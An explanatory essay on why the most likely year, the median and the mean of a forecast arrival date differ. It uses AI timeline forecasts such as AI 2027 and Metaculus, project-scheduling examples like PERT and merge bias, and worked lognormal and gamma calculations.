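# Mode and Median in Forecasts of Arrival Dates, and Why a Step-by-Step Scenario May Match Neither

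## What do the mode, median and mean of an arrival date tell you?

An arrival date is the date on which the world first reaches a defined milestone, such as a crewed landing on Mars, the opening of a delayed airport or the first AI system that can do a programmer's whole job. Nobody knows such a date in advance, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates and then usually has to sum up the spread in a single year. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI systems coming to outdo humans at every task during 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though the dates by which they gave such systems even odds of arriving were later. These views were consistent because the most likely year can come well before the date with even odds.

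### A distribution over dates

A timelines distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for every possible arrival date, including never. Here is an invented one for a milestone that may come soon but may never come.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 43% |
| Year 3 | 13% | 56% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 66% |
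| Year 5 | 8% | 74% |
| Year 6 | 6% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | somewhere from 80% to 100% |

The right-hand column holds the cumulative probability, a running total that is 25% after one year, 25% plus 18% after two, and so on. A percentile is the date by which a stated share of the probability has accumulated. In this table the 80th percentile is the end of year 6, and the 10th percentile falls in the first half of year 1. Forecasters often quote the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile and call it an 80% interval. The table doesn't show where that interval ends, because the 90th percentile lies in the last row. If more than 10 of the 20 points in that row belong to "never", no date reaches 90%.

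Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose year 1 passes and the milestone has not arrived. The 25 points for year 1 drop out, and the forecaster rescales the remaining 75 so that they add up to 100%. The chance of arrival in year 2 is now 18 out of 75, or 24%. Statisticians call this a hazard, meaning the chance that the milestone arrives in the next period given that it has not yet arrived. Although the forecaster has not changed any opinion about the milestone, year 2 is now the most likely year, and the even-odds date has moved from year 3 to year 4.

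Conditional probabilities also give the chance that several things all happen, known as their joint probability. For the milestone to arrive in year 2, it must fail to arrive in year 1 (75%) and then arrive in year 2 given that failure (24%), and 75% of 24% is the 18% in the table. The calculation is simpler when two events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The milestone's arrival in year 1 and a fair coin's landing heads are independent, so the chance of both is 25% times 50%, or 12.5%. The stages of a real project are seldom independent. A builder who overran on the foundations will probably overrun on the roof too, because the crew and budget are the same, so multiplying the probabilities of the two overruns as if they were independent would give the wrong answer.

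### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the single most likely value. For dates, it is the calendar year with the highest probability, or modal year. In the table, the modal year is year 1, with a probability of 25%. The forecaster thinks year 1 is more likely than any other single year, but also that there is a 75% chance the milestone will not arrive in year 1. The forecaster would want odds of three to one before betting that it will.

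A real distribution has the same feature. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), described the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, then held for an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. The even-odds year was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (Those figures are now out of date: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo among them, put the chance of such a system before 2028 at somewhere from 35% to 65%.)

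Ord also sorted Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term. The current term got 28%, the next one 35% and the one after that 13%. The most likely year, 2028, was in the current term, but the most likely term was the next one. This is partly because less than three years of the current term remained, but the mode of any distribution has this weakness, because it depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. The last row of the table combines every year after the sixth with "never", so it would not be a modal year even if it held 40%.

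The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. In the table, the cumulative probability is 43% at the end of year 2 and 56% at the end of year 3, so the median falls in year 3, slightly past the middle if the 13 points are spread evenly over the year. Using months or decades instead of years does not change the median. It also doesn't depend on how late the late arrivals are, so it would be the same if the forecaster put all 20 points of the last row on year 7, on year 70 or on never.

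The median does depend on whether "never" counts. Suppose all 20 points belong to never, and someone asks for the median date assuming the milestone arrives. Only 80 points are left, and 43 of them are in the first two years, so the median moves earlier, to year 2. Two people who agree on this table could report medians in different years because one of them left out the cases where the milestone never arrives and didn't say so.

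The mean is calculated by multiplying each possible date by its probability and adding the results. This usually fails for an arrival date, because "never" is not a date that can be multiplied. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways of handling this. The mean is infinite if "never" is treated as infinitely late, and undefined if "never" is given no value. This happens whenever "never" has any probability above zero, however small.

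The usual fix is the conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where the milestone does arrive. This mean is defined, but it depends heavily on the part of the forecast that the forecaster knows least about. Suppose that, of the last 20 points, 5 are for the milestone never arriving and 15 are for arrival after year 6. If those late arrivals come in year 20 on average, the conditional mean is about year 5.4. If they come in year 50 on average, it is about year 10.2. The first six rows, the mode and the median are the same in both cases.

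The mode, median and mean coincide in a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, but differ when a distribution is skewed. Arrival dates are commonly right-skewed, with a longer tail of late dates than of early ones. NIST, the US standards agency, shows the effect in its statistics handbook using 10,000 random numbers from each of several distributions. For a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, the mode was 0.680, the median 0.989 and the mean 1.677. For an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and declines from there, the figures were 0.254, 0.684 and 1.001. (The 0.254 is only the midpoint of the tallest bar in the chart, so it depends partly on the width of the bars.) NIST says that in such cases it is not at all obvious which of the three is the more meaningful "typical value".

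Many forecasts come from computer models with uncertain inputs, such as how fast a technology is improving and how far it still has to go. To find the median arrival date, a forecaster runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation), sorts the resulting dates and takes the middle one. It is quicker to set every input to its own median and run the model once, but this gives a different number that is easily mistaken for the median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) calls it the "arrival date with median parameters" and lists it separately from the median arrival date because the two sometimes differ significantly.

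### Three things a "best guess" can be

Every number so far can be worked out from a table of years and probabilities, without knowing how the milestone comes about. People also use "best guess" for a story of how it comes about. The AI Futures Project used the phrase for its whole scenario. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, the host Daniel Filan asked Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, whether readers should take it as plausible, as most likely or as the median outcome.

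The most likely whole story is the complete sequence of events with the highest joint probability. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from an AI safety research institute, uses the term "modal narrative" for a story that is more likely than any other particular story, and distinguishes it from the median. The most likely story can still be very unlikely. If a story has ten turning points, each of which could go three ways, there are 59,049 possible stories, and one that was a hundred times more likely than the average would still have a chance of under 0.2%.

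A forecaster can also write a scenario and report the year in which the milestone arrives in it, without adding up any probabilities. Each row of the table, by contrast, is the total probability of all the scenarios that end in that year, and many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large total. Suppose the 25% for year 1 comes from twenty-five scenarios with a 1% chance each, the 18% for year 2 comes from two scenarios with chances of 10% and 8%, and no scenario ending in any other year reaches 10%. The most likely single scenario then ends in year 2, although the modal year is still year 1 and the median still falls in year 3. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly give any of the three years as a best guess.

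### Choosing the next step and drawing it

Scenario writers usually start from the present and repeatedly write down what happens next. Hardly any of them compare 59,049 stories. At each step, the writer has some probabilities, explicit or not, for the next event given the story so far, and can use them in two quite different ways.

One method is to choose the most likely next event, or the most likely length of time until it. This choice is the conditional mode, and building a story by taking it at every step is the stepwise most-likely method. The other is to draw each next event at random according to its probability, which produces a random draw of a story. Computer scientists know both methods from language models, which write text by choosing one small piece at a time. *COMS 4705*, a set of Columbia University course notes on language processing, calls the first method "greedy decoding"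 and the second "sampling". The notes distinguish both from a search for the most likely text as a whole. Greedy decoding approximates that search with far less computation, because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length.

Suppose a thousand writers each use the table to settle when the milestone arrives. If they each choose the most likely year, all thousand write year 1. If they each draw an answer at random using the table's probabilities, about 250 write year 1, about 180 write year 2, about 130 write year 3, and about 200 end up in the last row. Together, the drawn answers reproduce the table and have a median in year 3. A drawn answer matches what actually happens about 17% of the time (counting the last row as one outcome), against 25% for year 1. Choosing is therefore the better way to bet on one step, but it gives the same answer every time, so a reader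 can't tell from that answer whether year 1 had a 25% or a 95% chance.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the example of an upheaval with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, while one who draws outcomes at random according to their probabilities will include it in about three months out of every hundred. Lifland gave this as a reason not to simply list the most likely event at each point, because the resulting story can have too few "crazy things".

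## Why does the most likely year often come before the median, and by how much?

A future milestone cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit on how late it can come. If a forecaster expects it in about five years, it can arrive at most about five years early, but it could be fifty or more years late. This is the main reason arrival dates are usually right-skewed and the most likely year tends to fall before the median. Max Harms, who wrote the MIRI essay on *AI 2027*, pointed out that a hardware breakthrough can't speed up AI development as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilization can slow it down.

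The mode also comes before the median when the hazard is the same every year. Suppose it is 10%. The chance of arrival in year 1 is then 10%. For year 2 it is 9%, because there is only a 90% chance that the milestone hasn't already arrived, and for year 3 it is 8.1%. Year 1 is therefore the modal year, even though its hazard is no higher than any other year's, and the median falls in year 7. The modal year is still year 1 if the hazard is 20% or 1% a year, but the median falls in year 4 with a 20% hazard and in year 69 with a 1% hazard.

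A later year can be the most likely one only if the hazard rises fast enough to offset the shrinking chance that the arrival is still to come. After a year with a hazard of 20%, the next year needs a hazard above 25% to be more likely, because 25% of the remaining 80% is 20%. The most likely year can therefore come while the hazard is still rising.

In many AI forecasts, the hazard climbs for some years and then levels off or falls. The AI Futures Project explained on its blog that it expects computing power and human labour to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years in the right tail. Evidence that AI will take longer could therefore leave the forecasters less sure of the date than before.

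### A worked example

The lognormal distribution is a convenient way to calculate the gap between the most likely year and the median. A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Lognormal values are always positive, as waiting times must be, and they spread evenly around the median in ratios, so the milestone is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double. *Analyzing lognormal data* (2025), a guide for biologists and pharmacologists, explains that lognormal distributions come from processes in which factors multiply, while normal distributions come from processes in which they add.

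Two numbers fix the distribution. The first, μ, is the average of the logarithm of the waiting time, and σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, so a larger σ means more uncertainty. Then:

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The mode is where the curve is highest, and the curve's height at *t* years is proportional to (1/*t*) × exp(−(ln *t* − μ)²/2σ²). The second factor is largest at the median, but 1/*t* is larger for earlier dates, so the peak comes before the median. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln *t* = μ − σ². *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*, a paper on modelling in the life sciences, starts from the median, which is often easier: the mode is the median times exp(−σ²), and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2).

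If a lognormal forecast has a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.2 and 11.1 years. The mode is 5 × exp(−0.64), or 2.6 years, which is about half the median. The mean is 5 × exp(0.32), or 6.9 years.

With a σ of 0.8, the chance that the milestone has arrived by the mode is only 21%. On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ², or σ standard deviations, below the centre of the bell curve. The chance is therefore Φ(−σ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This formula does not depend on the median, so the chance is the same whether the median is 5 months or 500 years. The next table keeps the median at 5 years and changes only σ.

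| σ | 10th to 90th percentile (years) | Mode (years) | Mean (years) | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 to 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 to 9.5 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 to 13.9 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 21% |
| 1.2 | 1.1 to 23.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 | 12% |

When a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the mode moves earlier. Readers can easily mistake this earlier "most likely date" for a sign that the forecaster has become more confident that the milestone is near.

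In the top row the three statistics nearly coincide. According to *Analyzing lognormal data*, a lognormal becomes almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution when σ falls to roughly 0.26 (the guide gives this as an exp(σ) of 1.3). Once σ is above 0.67, the mode comes before the 25th percentile. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* describes a program for recording expert judgements that uses this relationship to choose a distribution, fitting a lognormal when an expert's best guess is below the expert's own 25th percentile.

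Some real forecasts are wider than any row of the table. Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In 2026 the median answer was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months. That range is very lopsided in months but not far from even in ratios, because the median is 3.3 times the 25th percentile and the 75th percentile is 4.2 times the median. A lognormal with this spread would have a σ of about 1.95. Its mode would be less than one month, and the chance of arrival by then would be under 3%. The real curve won't be exactly lognormal, so the one-month figure is only illustrative, but with this much uncertainty the most likely value is a very poor guide to how long the wait will be.

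### What "never" does to each statistic

Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone never arrives, and keeps the same lognormal for the cases where it does. Every point on the curve drops to 70% of its former height, so the peak stays at 2.6 years.

The median moves much later, to about 7.9 years. It is now the date by which 50 of the 70 remaining percentage points have accumulated, which is the 71st percentile of the original lognormal. The chance of arrival by the mode falls from 21% to 15%. If the chance of never arriving is 40%, the median is 10.8 years, and at 49% it is 26 years. At 50% or more, there is normally no median date.

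The mode is still 2.6 years in all of these cases, and it would be 2.6 years even for a forecaster who gave the milestone a 1% chance of ever happening. Someone who hears only the modal date can't tell how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is to happen at all.

### What moves the mode and leaves the median alone

The mode also depends on the scale used for time. On a logarithmic scale, the curve in the worked example becomes a normal bell curve with its peak at 5 years. The median is 5 years on both scales, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the dates.

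Dividing the same forecast into periods makes the reason clearer. With periods of one year, the third year is the most likely, with a probability of 13.6%, just ahead of the fourth with 12.9%. With periods that each double the waiting time, the probabilities are:

- 10% for 1 to 2 years
- 26% for 2 to 4 years
- 33% for 4 to 8 years
- 21% for 8 to 16 years

The most likely period is now 4 to 8 years. Both answers are correct, because the peak on an ordinary time axis shows where there is the most probability per year, while the peak on a logarithmic axis shows where there is the most probability per doubling. The formula includes the factor 1/*t* because a single year is a larger part of a doubling early on than it is later.

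This matters when reading a peak off a chart. Metaculus defines the height of its curves as probability per unit of length, and marks the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles with vertical lines, but not the mode. *metaculus and medians*, a post on LessWrong, describes a Metaculus question about the number of infections in an outbreak that used a logarithmic scale. The post calls this a good choice because a misjudgement could change the outcome by a multiple, but the peak of such a curve is not the most likely number in the ordinary sense.

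The width of the periods can change which period is most likely, even on an ordinary calendar, as it did when Toby Ord sorted Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term. The effect is larger when a forecast has two peaks. Suppose a team might finish a machine with its current design in about two years, or might have to start again with a new design and finish in about seven.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Later or never |
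|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 18% | 8% | 5% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 6% |

The modal year is year 2. But if the years are grouped into two-year periods, the most likely period is years 7 and 8, with 29%, compared with 22% for years 1 and 2. The median is in year 6 in either case.

Suppose the team has a slightly bad week, and the forecaster moves one percentage point from year 2 to year 7. Year 2 now has 17% and year 7 has 18%, so the modal year jumps by five years, while the median moves by one month. If the forecaster had published only the modal year, readers would think the project had suffered a major setback.

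### When the usual order fails

*Mean, Median, and Skew* (Paul von Hippel, 2005) shows that the mode, median and mean of a right-skewed distribution don't always come in that order. Many statistics textbooks teach this order, and the paper quotes one that says it "always" holds.

The rule does hold for many standard distributions. Von Hippel reports that statisticians have proved it for the gamma, beta and F distributions, and for a large class of smooth, single-peaked curves that includes the whole Pearson family. The gamma distributions include the exponential, which describes the constant hazard at the start of this section. The lognormal also obeys the rule, as its formulas show.

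The rule fails much more often when a variable can take only a few separate values. In a 2002 US survey that asked how many adults lived in each household, the answers had a long tail to the right, yet the mean was lower than both the median and the mode. Of the answers, 49% were equal to the median, 38% were below it and 13% were above. Lawrence Lesser gave another example in a *Letter to the Editor* (2005) about von Hippel's paper. If each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of success, the number of successes is right-skewed, but its mode, median and mean are all exactly 1.

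Because calendar years are discrete, the modal year and the median year will often be the same when a forecaster is fairly sure of a date and spreads the probability over only three or four years. They must be the same if one year has more than half the probability.

Smooth curves can break the rule too, though usually by less. Von Hippel's example is a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard grows as a fixed power of the time elapsed. When that power is about 2.4, the distribution is very slightly right-skewed, but the mean comes first, then the median, then the mode. The mode of a Weibull distribution comes after the median when the power exceeds about 2.26. For an arrival date, this would mean progress that keeps accelerating. The gap is small even when the hazard grows as the fourth power of time, which puts the longer tail on the early side. With a median of 5 years, the mode is then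 about 5.1 years.

Von Hippel adds a tall, very narrow spike far out on the right of an ordinary right-skewed curve. The spike becomes the mode, while the median, the mean and the skew hardly change. A legal deadline or a fixed launch date could easily create such a spike in a forecast, and the most likely date might then come well after the median.

A forecaster can reasonably expect the mode to come before the median if the forecast is broad, with one smooth peak and a long late tail. If there are two plausible routes to the milestone, a deadline, or a range of only a few years, the forecaster has to check the actual probabilities to see which comes first.

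### Forecasts of AI with an early peak

Public forecasts in April 2025 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence had the broad, single-peaked shape. In the MIRI essay, Harms compared graphs from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Both peaked in 2027 or at the very end of it, and both had a median in 2031. If the peak is taken as the end of 2027 and the median as the middle of 2031, a lognormal starting in April 2025 would need a σ of about 0.9, a little more than in the worked example, and would give about an 18% chance of arrival by the peak.

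On Metaculus, each forecaster submits a whole distribution, and the platform combines them. The peak at 2027 therefore did not mean that more people had picked that year than any other. A forecaster whose median was 2035 could still have added a good deal of probability to 2027.

Two forecasts can also differ even if they have the same mode and median. In the comments on the MIRI essay, Harms wrote that a 95% chance of arrival before 2050, if nobody paused AI development, matched the view on Metaculus. Another commenter replied with several Metaculus questions, even the last of which gave only about 80% by 2050. Harms agreed and said the more confident graph had come from Manifold. The questions defined the milestone differently, so the comparison is loose, but neither the mode nor the median would have shown a disagreement about what happens after 2050.

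The skew was still there in 2026, when the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system had a median of November 2030, a 25th percentile of March 2028 and a 75th percentile of October 2036. The 75th percentile was almost six years after the median, while the 25th was less than three years before it.

In the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, changing the starting assumptions moved the median much more than the mode. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete. Soon after publication, a critic ran it with a wide variety of starting lengths and objected that the results barely changed. Eli Lifland replied that the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, which was a large change. The modes were all around 2027 or 2028, but Lifland thought this reasonable, because investment and the number of human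 researchers could not keep growing at the same pace, and progress would probably slow down in about 2029. On this view, the hazard is highest just before the slowdown, whatever the starting length. With a shorter starting length, fewer of the simulated futures reach the milestone before the slowdown, and the rest are spread over many later years.

The critic gave a less favorable explanation, based on the 40% to 45% of simulations in which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. Because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, AI in these simulations could handle tasks of unlimited length within ten times as long as the first doubling took, however short its tasks were at the start. These simulations therefore produced early arrivals that hardly moved when the starting point changed. There were enough of them to set the mode, but they made up less than half of all simulations,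 so the median also depended on the rest, which did respond to the starting point.

Lifland later accepted that some of the model's behaviour was unreasonable when the starting length was very low. One example in the discussion was an AI system limited to 15-nanosecond tasks. The agreement between the modes was therefore weaker evidence for 2027 than it looked. It came partly from an expected slowdown, which is a claim about the world, and partly from a simplification in the code.

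Lifland told AXRP that the timeline of *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, that median had moved later, while the team's modal year was still about 2027.

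## Do the most likely lengths of the steps add up to the most likely total?

Forecasters often estimate when a milestone will arrive by dividing the path to it into steps, estimating how long each step will take and adding up the estimates. In October 2025, in a LessWrong discussion of how well *AI 2027* was holding up, a commenter argued that adding up a series of conditional modes does not give the overall mode. The commenter said that because timelines can't be negative and are right-skewed, the sum would systematically be too early, except perhaps if the steps were correlated in some very particular way.

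This gap is separate from the one between a forecast's mode and its median, and it can be much larger. It appears in the standard textbook cases and is often wide. But the commenter's claim does not always hold, and how the steps depend on one another matters as much as their skew.

### Independent steps in a row

Suppose a milestone needs five independent steps, one after another, each with a constant hazard and an average length of one year. The length of each step then follows an exponential distribution, whose most likely value is zero, so the five modes add up to zero. But the milestone can't arrive immediately, because that would require all five steps to take no time.

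The height of the curve for the total, at *t* years, is *t*⁴ × exp(−*t*)/24. As the total gets longer, exp(−*t*) shrinks, but *t*⁴ grows because a longer total can be divided among five steps in more ways. Their product is highest at 4 years, so that is the mode of the total. The median is about 4.7 years and the mean is 5. The sum of the modes is therefore four years earlier than the most likely total, which is about eight months earlier than the median.

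Gamma distributions give a more general rule. A gamma distribution has a shape *k* and a scale θ, its mean is *k*θ, and its mode is (*k* − 1)θ if the shape is at least 1. (The exponential is the case where *k* is 1.) When independent gamma steps have the same scale, their total is also a gamma distribution with that scale, and its shape is the sum of the steps' shapes, *K*. For *n* steps:

- sum of the modes = (*K* − *n*)θ
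- mode of the total = (*K* − 1)θ
- gap = (*n* − 1)θ

The gap between the most likely total and the sum of the steps' most likely lengths grows with each extra step, even if the forecaster's view of the whole project stays the same. Suppose the project's length has a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 years and a scale of 0.5 years, so its most likely length, or mode, is 4.5 years. If the forecaster divides the project into two equal steps, their modes add up to 4 years. With five equal steps they add up to 2.5 years, and with ten they add up to zero. A forecaster who adds modes can therefore make the predicted date much earlier by dividing the work more finely.

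Lognormal steps have no such exact formula, but approximations show the same effect. For example, five independent steps might each have a median of 6 months and a σ of 0.8, the same spread as in the previous section's worked example. Each step then has a mode of 3.2 months and a mean of 8.3 months. The modes add up to 16 months, the medians to 30 and the means to 41. A lognormal with the same mean and variance as the total has a mode of about 32 months and a median of about 38. The most likely total is therefore about twice the sum of the most likely lengths.

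Each step has a 21% chance of finishing within its own most likely length, but the whole project has only about a 1% chance of finishing within 16 months. Adding the medians gives 30 months, which is better but still too optimistic, since the project has only about a one-in-four chance of finishing by then. Of the three statistics, only the mean always adds up correctly. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions and whether or not the steps are independent.

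Another commenter in the thread explained the problem by noting that each step can run much further over its expected length than under it, which is the usual reason for right skew. This is a good explanation of why the average total is longer than the sum of the modes, but it doesn't show where the most likely total falls, which also depends on how many combinations of step lengths produce each total.

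### Where the claim fails

Consider two independent steps that each take 0, 1 or 5 years, with chances of 35%, 40% and 25%. These lengths are never negative, and they are right-skewed. The most likely length of each step is 1 year, so the modes add up to 2 years. The possible totals are:

| Total (years) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.25% | 28% | 16% | 17.5% | 20% | 6.25% |

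The most likely total is 1 year, which is a year less than the sum of the modes. A total of 2 years requires both steps to take exactly a year, while a total of 1 year can happen in two ways, since either step can take a year while the other takes no time. The sum of the modes happens to equal the median here, so it would not mislead someone who wanted an even-odds date.

There is also no gap when the steps are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The most likely total is then the sum of the most likely lengths, and it is also the median and the mean. According to the *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, which the US Department of Defense and NASA published in 2014, a total of cost estimates can only be the most likely value if every part is a most likely value "with perfectly symmetrical uncertainty", which in practice is never the case. This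 condition is slightly too strict mathematically, because a right-skewed part and a left-skewed part can offset each other, but few cost estimators could count on that.

If the steps are left-skewed, adding their modes overestimates the most likely total instead. Suppose each of five independent steps can take at most one year, with one year the most likely length and shorter lengths steadily less likely. The modes add up to 5 years, the longest the project could take, but the most likely total is about 3.4 years. Step lengths tend to be left-skewed when people use all the time they have, so adding up firm deadlines could give too late a date.

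### Steps that run late together

The examples so far assume independent steps. Suppose instead that every step stretches or shrinks by the same ratio, perhaps because they all depend on one budget. If the first lognormal step takes twice its median, so do the other four. The total is then five times the length of one step, and its mode is five times that step's mode. The sum of the modes and the most likely total are therefore both 16 months.

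Most projects are probably somewhere between these extremes. The cost analyst Stephen Book gave examples from aerospace in *How to Make Your Point Estimate Look Like a Cost-Risk Analysis* (2004). Technical problems with a radar can add weight and cost to the power supply, the platform and the software. A delay in one part of a programme also raises the cost of others, because their staff still need paying while they wait. Cost estimators call this the "standing army effect".

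The table below shows how such links affect the five lognormal steps. In the middle row, the logarithms of any two lengths have a correlation of 0.5. The first column of figures gives the sum of the conditional modes, where the forecaster chooses the most likely length of each step given the lengths already chosen. The modes and medians in the first two rows are approximate.

| Relation between the steps | Sum of conditional modes (months) | Mode of the total | Median | Mean |
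|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 13 | 23 | 34 | 41 |
| All stretch by the same ratio | 16 | 16 | 30 | 41 |

The middle row has the earliest sum. The forecaster chooses 3.2 months for the first step, which is well below its median. A quick first step is evidence that the later ones will be quick too, so their conditional modes fall to 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 months. But the forecaster has only assumed that the first step is quick, and treating that assumption as evidence makes each later optimistic choice look more reasonable.

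The exception for "very particular" correlations was therefore sensible. If the steps stretch in exact proportion, the gap between the sum of conditional modes and the most likely total disappears, while a moderate correlation only narrows it, from 16 months to about 10. But the median is still later than both. Correlation spreads out the total because bad luck in one part no longer tends to be offset by good luck in another, as *An Overview of Correlation* explains for cost estimates. As the steps become more correlated, the gap between the total's mode and its median grows from about 6 months to 14. In every row, the sum of conditional modes is more than a year earlier than the median.

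### Parallel tasks and alternative routes

Adding the lengths of the steps makes sense only if each step starts after the one before it ends. When several tasks run in parallel and the milestone needs all of them, the slowest one determines the date. Suppose three independent tasks run in parallel, each with the same lognormal distribution as before. The median for each task is 6 months, but the median for finishing all three is 11.6 months. The chance that all three finish within 3.2 months, the mode for each task, is about 1%.

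Schedulers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives the example of a building that needs both an electrical and a plumbing test. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. With a third test at the same odds, the chance that all three finish on time is 22%.

The guidance also describes the schedule for a US Coast Guard cutter, in which 57 activities led into a single delivery milestone. If each activity had a 99% chance of being on time and they were all independent, the chance of meeting the milestone would be only 56%. The chance would be higher if the activities shared causes of delay. If they were always all on time or all late together, it would be 99%.

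Merge bias affects one of the best-known planning methods, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), developed for the US Navy in the late 1950s. For each task, the planner estimates a minimum, a most likely and a maximum length, and calculates the mean as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6. The planner then adds the means along the path expected to take longest (the critical path). This avoids adding modes, but it ignores the chance that another path will take longer.

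According to *Project schedule risk analysis*, PERT is a good approximation for a project with only one path, but it understates the risk for almost any real schedule. In 1966, *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* described PERT's approximations as already known to give optimistic completion times and identify the wrong critical path. The same year, *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found that the bias could be very large in a real project. The bias is worst when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and a lot of uncertainty. A manager may then think the chances of finishing on time are very good when they are very poor.

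Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If any one of the three tasks is enough to reach the milestone, the fastest one sets the date. The median then falls from 6 months to 3.1, and there is a 51% chance that at least one task finishes within 3.2 months. A forecaster who estimates the length of only the most promising route will tend to predict too late a date, unless the routes all depend on the same thing. A technology forecast can err early or late depending on whether its milestone needs several breakthroughs or just one of several.

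### Can shocks delay more than they accelerate?

In the MIRI essay, Max Harms gave another reason for thinking that a step-by-step date would be too early. A writer who keeps choosing the most plausible next step will leave out events such as heavy tariffs on computer chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or drastic new regulation. Harms thought that such shocks could cause more delay than good surprises could make up for. Harms therefore dated the loss of human control to the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but put the median at around 2030 or 2031. Harms also compared the method to planning building and software projects, which people tend to expect to finish too soon (the planning fallacy).

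Harms is right about the size of the shocks in months, but the median also depends on how likely each kind of shock is. Suppose a 30-month plan has a 10% chance of a disaster that adds 36 months and, independently, a 60% chance of a breakthrough that saves 6. The disaster is six times as large as the breakthrough, yet the median is 24 months and the mean is still 30.

Whether the forecaster measures shocks in months or in ratios also matters. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that something halves the 30 months and a one-in-four chance that something doubles them. Halving would save 15 months and doubling would add 30, so the mean moves later, to almost 34 months, but the median stays at 30. Shocks move the median later only if they make the project more likely to finish after its planned date than before it, and bad shocks being larger than good ones doesn't guarantee that.

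Cost estimators plan for shocks in both directions. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* lists opportunities, such as better labour productivity and more efficient production, as well as threats. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* gives a worked example for an unmanned aircraft, in which errors in judging the size of the software could reduce its cost to 76% of the estimate or raise it to 140%. This range is much less lopsided when measured in ratios, because the cost would fall by a factor of 1.32 in the best case and rise by a factor of 1.40 in the worst. The ranges for labour productivity (97% to 105%) and general estimating errors (97% to 106%) are only slightly uneven.

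These are ordinary project risks, but Harms was writing mostly about wars and political upheavals. The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* advises analysts to leave such events out in most cases, and gives natural disasters, bankruptcies and the attacks of September 11 as examples. So an official cost estimate can include a risk analysis and still omit the shocks Harms had in mind.

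Harms's argument works only if there are many such shocks. For shocks alone to move the median from the end of 2027 to 2030 or 2031, about half of all possible futures would have to contain a net delay of roughly three years. New tariffs would hardly cause a delay that long. If each sufficiently severe shock had a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, it would take seven possible shocks to make at least one more likely than not. Harms gave only a handful of examples and an "et cetera", so the argument depends heavily on what else belongs on the list. It seems more likely that shocks account for part of the gap and that ordinary steps taking longer than their most likely lengths account for much of the rest.

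### Why median inputs need not give the median date

Forecasters who avoid modes can make a similar mistake with medians. The "arrival date with median parameters" comes from a single run of the model with each parameter set to its median. It may differ from the median arrival date, depending on how the model combines its inputs.

Multiplying the medians of the inputs gives the median total when the model only multiplies independent lognormal inputs. Suppose an AI system's abilities must double a median of 8 more times, each doubling takes a median of 5 months, and both inputs are lognormal. The logarithm of the total time is the sum of two normal variables, so it is also normal, and its median is the sum of their medians. Converting back to months gives a median of exactly 8 × 5 = 40, however uncertain the two inputs are.

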